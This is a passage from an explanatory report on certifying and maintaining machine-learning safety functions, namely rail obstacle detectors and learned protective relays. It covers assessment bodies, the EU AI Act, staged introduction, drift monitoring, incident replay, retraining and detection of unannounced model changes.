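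A separate challenge would apply AI to the safety documents. According to Power Magazine, the tools would interpret safety requirements for nuclear weapons facilities, automate safety analyses and cut the time for planning and documentation by more than half. Civilian nuclear plants might later use the same approach. The department wants every step to leave a record that auditors can trace to its source. These records would help a reviewer confirm that a statement in the analysis is accurate, but the reviewer would still need time and independent knowledge of the plant to notice a hazard the analysis left out.

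## Get the case accepted and keep it valid after changes

A safety case needs an assessor with the authority to reject it. In European rail, public bodies have that authority, while in power protection it rests mostly with the utility that owns the relay.

### Who judges the case

A European applicant must satisfy several reviewers. A notified body checks the design against European technical specifications, and an independent assessment body reviews how the applicant identified and controlled the hazards. The EU's railway agency or a national authority such as EPSF then authorises the whole vehicle, while national authorities also authorise fixed installations. Because nobody authorises a machine learning model separately, a supplier cannot get an obstacle detector approved once and then sell it for any train.

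Boucault and colleagues describe a system that combines authorisation with supervision of how companies operate, maintain and modify what the authority has approved, and with lessons from incidents. EPSF wants any subsystem that contains a model to be certifiable and auditable, and its behaviour in service to be reproducible. Boucault and colleagues expect that some of these aims may need further research.

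Power protection has no equivalent of vehicle authorisation. Manufacturers test relays against product standards such as the IEC 60255 series, and the utility decides which relay to install and with what settings. In North America, NERC's standards require owners to maintain relays, coordinate their settings and investigate misoperations. A relay that uses a trained model would have to meet these requirements too, but there appears to be no rule on what evidence a utility needs before it lets the model trip a breaker. Routine maintenance would not provide that evidence, because a technician who injects a simulated fault into a relay confirms only that the hardware and settings still work. A model could keep passing that test even after changes to the network had left it unable to recognise real faults.

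In the United States, the Federal Railroad Administration oversees train control on main lines, while the Federal Transit Administration and state agencies oversee metros and trams. In a conference talk on their rules, *Certifying AI in Safety-Critical Systems*, Lauthier (2026) says AI is exceptionally difficult to certify to SIL 3 or 4 without extensive additional controls. He recommends, among other things, giving AI an advisory role under a certified control system.

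British authorities expect organisations to demonstrate that a system is safe, normally by following recognised standards. Where no such standard exists, the IET says an organisation can argue from first principles, and it recommends caution if the consequences could be severe and the risk is uncertain. Learned safety functions have no accepted standard, so the safety case has to demonstrate much of what compliance with one would normally show.

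### Two routes through the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which include many safety components. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties and defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Obstacle detectors and learned relays could both meet this definition, but they would qualify as high-risk under different provisions.

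| | Rail | Electricity supply |
|---|---|---|
| Why a system is high-risk | It is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment | It is a safety component in the management and operation of the supply |
| Original date | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| New date | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Source of the detailed duties | Future rail legislation | The AI Act itself |
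| Who assesses the system | Rail assessment bodies and authorities | The supplier |

One example of a safety component in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is an AI system that monitors a train's speed limits and prevents collisions. But the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping and human oversight do not apply directly to rail products. Under the European Commission's *Article 106*, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it adopts future rules on AI safety components under the rail interoperability directive. Until then, the high-risk label changes little for a train manufacturer.

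For electricity, the duties apply directly, but only under certain conditions. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft guidelines, explains that the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the company using it must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same fault detector could therefore be classed as high-risk at one utility but not at another.

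The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples for electricity that are hard to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdowns, is high-risk. A system that warns the control centre of a coming outage is not, and neither is one that finds anomalies for an operator to check. None of the examples is a protective relay. A model that can trip a breaker would probably be high-risk because it acts directly to protect the line, whereas an alarm for fallen conductors might not be.

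The Commission excluded the outage warning partly because a wrong warning does not cause an outage. That reasoning covers false alarms but not missed outages, which can leave operators unprepared if they have come to rely on the system. Under the Omnibus, which the EU adopted after the Commission published the draft, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component. This definition could include some of the systems the draft excludes.

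The Act applies to a high-risk system already in service on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A utility that installs a detector in 2027 might therefore avoid correcting a known weakness, because a significant design change would make the detector subject to the Act.

### Government guidance and New York's inventory

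CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment, such as relays and signalling. The agencies advise operators to first consider whether an established technology would meet their needs. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

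The agencies recommend limiting how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, and having a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. A relay has to trip long before a person could approve the decision, so a utility that strictly follows the first recommendation would keep learned models out of the trip decision. A utility that departs from this guidance should explain in its safety case what replaces the human. One option is the conventional relay element described earlier, whose output also has to indicate a trip before the model can trip the breaker.

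On 17 September 2026, New York State's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI within 60 days and disclose their AI policies, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission will compare these policies with common frameworks for AI governance. The order does not set a safety standard for any model, but the commission can use the inventory to identify models to ask about.

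### Four stages of introduction

An operator can introduce a model in four stages and state in the safety case what each one must show before the next begins.

| Stage | What the model may do | Evidence gained | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Record its answers | Misses and false alarms in each condition, on the real line and hardware | Every listed condition has enough independent demands, and none exceeds its error limit |
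| Advising | Alert a driver or engineer | How people respond, and whether they become less attentive | People with the model miss less than people did without it |
| Acting within limits | Brake or trip in a restricted operating domain | How the whole chain behaves, including brakes, breakers and the fallback | Needless actions stay within their limit, and the fallback works every time |
| Full use | Perform the function throughout the operating domain | A long record of rare events and gradual changes | Monitoring results stay within their limits, or the model returns to an earlier stage |

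During silent running, the model must have no way to influence the equipment it observes. CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system persistent access to that network. The operator also needs the separate record of obstacles or faults described earlier. Results from silent running add to the earlier tests but do not replace them.

**Advising.** People who receive alerts can become less careful when there is no alert. Suppose drivers miss 2 per cent of obstacles without the model. With it, they respond to every alert but miss 10 per cent of the obstacles that the model does not flag. If the model fails to flag 4 per cent of obstacles, only 0.4 per cent go unnoticed. If it fails to flag 30 per cent, 3 per cent go unnoticed, and the railway was safer without it. The break-even point is 20 per cent. The operator can measure how often drivers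 miss unflagged obstacles by withholding some alerts in a simulator.

**Acting within limits.** A railway might let the detector apply the brakes in a yard at up to 40 km/h, while a utility might let a model trip only lines the network can easily spare. The operator should then relax one limit at a time, because each change requires new evidence. For example, with the braking rate and three-second delay used earlier, the detector must meet its error budget at a distance of about 120 metres when the speed limit is 40 km/h, but about 250 metres when it is raised to 60 km/h.

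Connecting the detector to the brakes also changes the vehicle that the authority approved, so the operator may need a new authorisation or permission to test. The Omnibus allows EU countries to create frameworks for testing high-risk rail systems in real conditions, under a plan agreed with the responsible authority. The AI Act's existing six-month limit applies to these tests and may be extended by another six months. A railway that needs evidence from all four seasons would need the extension.

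Once the model is in full use, operators should schedule regular practice without it. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, which staff would need if the model returned to an earlier stage.

### Monitoring a model that does not change

Engineers usually freeze a safety-related model, keeping its parameters fixed after approval. Its accuracy can still decline if its surroundings change, which is called drift. EPSF therefore requires monitoring to check whether the subsystem remains accurate. Boucault and colleagues write that a decline could come from an ageing sensor, a replacement sensor with different sensitivity, a change in the tint of the windscreen in front of a camera, or a new housing for signal lights.

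Counting misses would reveal drift far too slowly, because even a fleet of 1,000 trains operating at the freight train's error budget would have only about one miss a year.

Operators therefore need measurements that reveal a problem before it causes an accident. For example, a train passes the same signal posts every day, so a computer can record how far away each post is when the detector first recognises it. Suppose the usual distance was 1,000 metres when the camera was new. At 120 km/h, the train has to detect obstacles at 890 metres. The operator could clean or inspect the camera when the recognition distance falls to 950 metres, and lower the speed limit before the distance reaches 890. These measurements would reveal a cloudy lens but not a failure to recognise fallen trees, so the operator would still need staged tests for that.

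Other useful signs are changes in image brightness, more frequent rejections by a checker, and more disagreements between channels. Lauthier recommends setting thresholds for drift and deciding which changes require recertification. If engineers do this before the system enters service, they are less likely to explain away a bad result.

Many changes are planned, so the operator does not have to wait for monitoring to detect them. If a utility connects a large solar plant, engineers can calculate the new fault currents and test the model on them before the plant starts up. Engineers should likewise test camera models on a new signal housing before it is installed. Drivers may see no difference, and a conventional review could approve the housing without checking whether a camera model still recognises the signal. Boucault and colleagues ask whether the existing process for railway modifications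 is sufficient. The process would be more likely to work if every proposal had to list the models that observe or measure the affected equipment.

They also ask whether the certification needs periodic review. There is a good case for it, because gradual changes may never trigger a review. For example, a camera can lose a little contrast each month without any event that counts as a modification.

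### Reproducing an incident

After an accident, investigators need to know whether the model contributed to it. For this, EPSF requires that they be able to run the subsystem in the state it was in at the time and that they have a recording of its input data. Boucault and colleagues leave open whether freezing the model is sufficient.

It usually isn't, because the answer also depends on software libraries, the processor, sensor calibration and thresholds. The stop-sign detector described earlier had to store its parameters less precisely on the car's computer, so a laboratory copy might give a different answer. If the system combines several images before it decides, investigators also need the earlier images and their exact timing. Before approval, engineers should check that replaying recorded journeys reproduces the train's outputs.

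EPSF has not settled which data to record. Raw sensor data let investigators find faults in the processing before the model, while data recorded at the model's input show exactly what it received. Keeping both is safest if storage allows. A camera that takes ten greyscale images a second, with two million pixels each and one byte per pixel, produces 72 GB an hour, or about 1.7 TB a day. A relay that records three voltages and three currents at 6,400 samples a second, with two bytes per sample, produces only 6.6 GB a day, so a utility could keep a full year on a 3 TB disk.

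A recorder that saves data only when the model raises an alarm loses the cases the model missed. It should also save data on events that do not depend on the model, such as a driver braking or a conventional relay tripping. Some reports arrive hours later, for instance when a track worker finds a damaged fence, so the train should keep at least a full day of data before overwriting it. Boucault and colleagues also ask how to store these records securely, and point to the juridical recording unit, the train's equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder.

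A replay shows what the model did but not why. To explain the error, investigators can change one feature of the recorded images at a time, such as glare, until the model detects the obstacle.

### What retraining does to old evidence

Retraining can change every parameter in a model, so a new version may fail where the old one succeeded. Suppose the old version missed 400 of 10,000 recorded obstacles and the new one misses 300. The new version might detect 250 of the obstacles the old one missed but miss 150 that the old one detected, perhaps mostly at level crossings. Engineers therefore have to compare the two versions case by case and within each group of cases, such as obstacles at level crossings.

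The IET recommends an impact assessment for any change in operation or maintenance, and says that retraining also means reworking the assurance case. Automated regression tests can check the new version against the original pass criteria. But these tests become less informative with repeated use, because developers learn which cases the model fails and adjust the model to them. Once developers add a missed obstacle to the training data, it can no longer serve as an independent test. Each retraining therefore needs some new test data.

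How much of the safety case has to be redone depends on the change:

| Change | Redo | Usually still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Data and training arguments, tests in every group, joint misses with other channels, timing | Hazards, THR, demand rate |
| New decision threshold | Miss and false-alarm results, joint misses, checks of delay | Data and training arguments |
| New camera or current sensor | Relevance of the data, tests in every group, timing, measurement margins in the checker | Hazards, demand rate |
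| New processor or software library | Tests on the installed system, timing, replay of recordings | Data argument, demand rate |
| New line or major network change | Hazards, demand rate, operating domain, tests in the new conditions | Verification of unchanged code |

A good checker can greatly reduce this work. In the track-clear demonstration, for example, the proof of the checker would still hold if engineers replaced the network, and they would mainly need to retest timing and how often the train brakes needlessly. If the claim instead depends on the network's own miss rate, they have to rebuild the central evidence.

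The training software can also invalidate evidence. Lauthier points out that railway standards place training programs and deployment tools in classes T2 and T3, which cover tools whose errors could hide a fault or introduce one into the final system. Commercial machine-learning tools lack the required qualification. If a developer updates such a tool between two versions of a model, differences between the versions may come from the tool as well as the data.

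Engineers should also find the cause of drift before they retrain. If the camera is dirty, retraining adapts the model to a fault that maintenance should have fixed. The IET warns of a worse cause, an attacker supplying biased data to influence the model's future decisions.

### Updates that nobody announces

All this depends on the operator knowing that something has changed. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, an article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes changes that may never enter a utility's approval process. A supplier might switch on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier, or update a model in a way that changes the recommendations staff see. An employee might connect an approved tool to a new source of data.

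NERC's CIP-010 standard requires utilities to record a baseline configuration for covered systems and to control changes to it. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can alter its behaviour without changing any file in that baseline. The utility's records would still be correct, but its test results would no longer apply to the model in use.

Contracts can prevent part of the problem. CISA and its partners advise operators to require details of every AI feature, control when features are on or off, and ask whether the product can work without a permanent internet connection. Suppliers should also report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. For a safety function, the contract should go further and forbid any change the operator has not approved. From December 2027, the AI Act will support such contracts for high-risk electricity systems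 by requiring a written agreement on the information and technical access that component suppliers must provide.

Operators can also check for themselves whether the model has changed. If the model is installed on a train or relay, a small conventional program can compute a digital fingerprint of the model file and block the model from starting if the fingerprint differs from the approved one. If the model runs elsewhere, the operator can send it the same recorded inputs every day and compare the answers. If an update changes one answer in 1,000, a random set of 3,000 inputs has a 95 per cent chance of revealing it, by the zero-failure rule. Comparing answers works only for models that always give the same answer to the same input, which many language models do not.

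### Questions for an assessor

1. Which hazard does the claim cover, and in what operating domain?
2. Which condition has the worst results, and how many independent demands support them?
3. Who measured how often the channels fail together?
4. What protects people if the model is wrong, late or switched off?
5. Did the tests use exactly the same model, software and hardware that will enter service?
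6. What must each stage of introduction show, and who can order a return to an earlier one?
7. Which measurement would reveal drift before an accident, and what will the operator do at each threshold?
8. Can investigators replay an incident and get the same output?
9. Who can change the model or its inputs, and how would the operator discover an unannounced change?
10. Which evidence predates the latest change, and why is it still valid?
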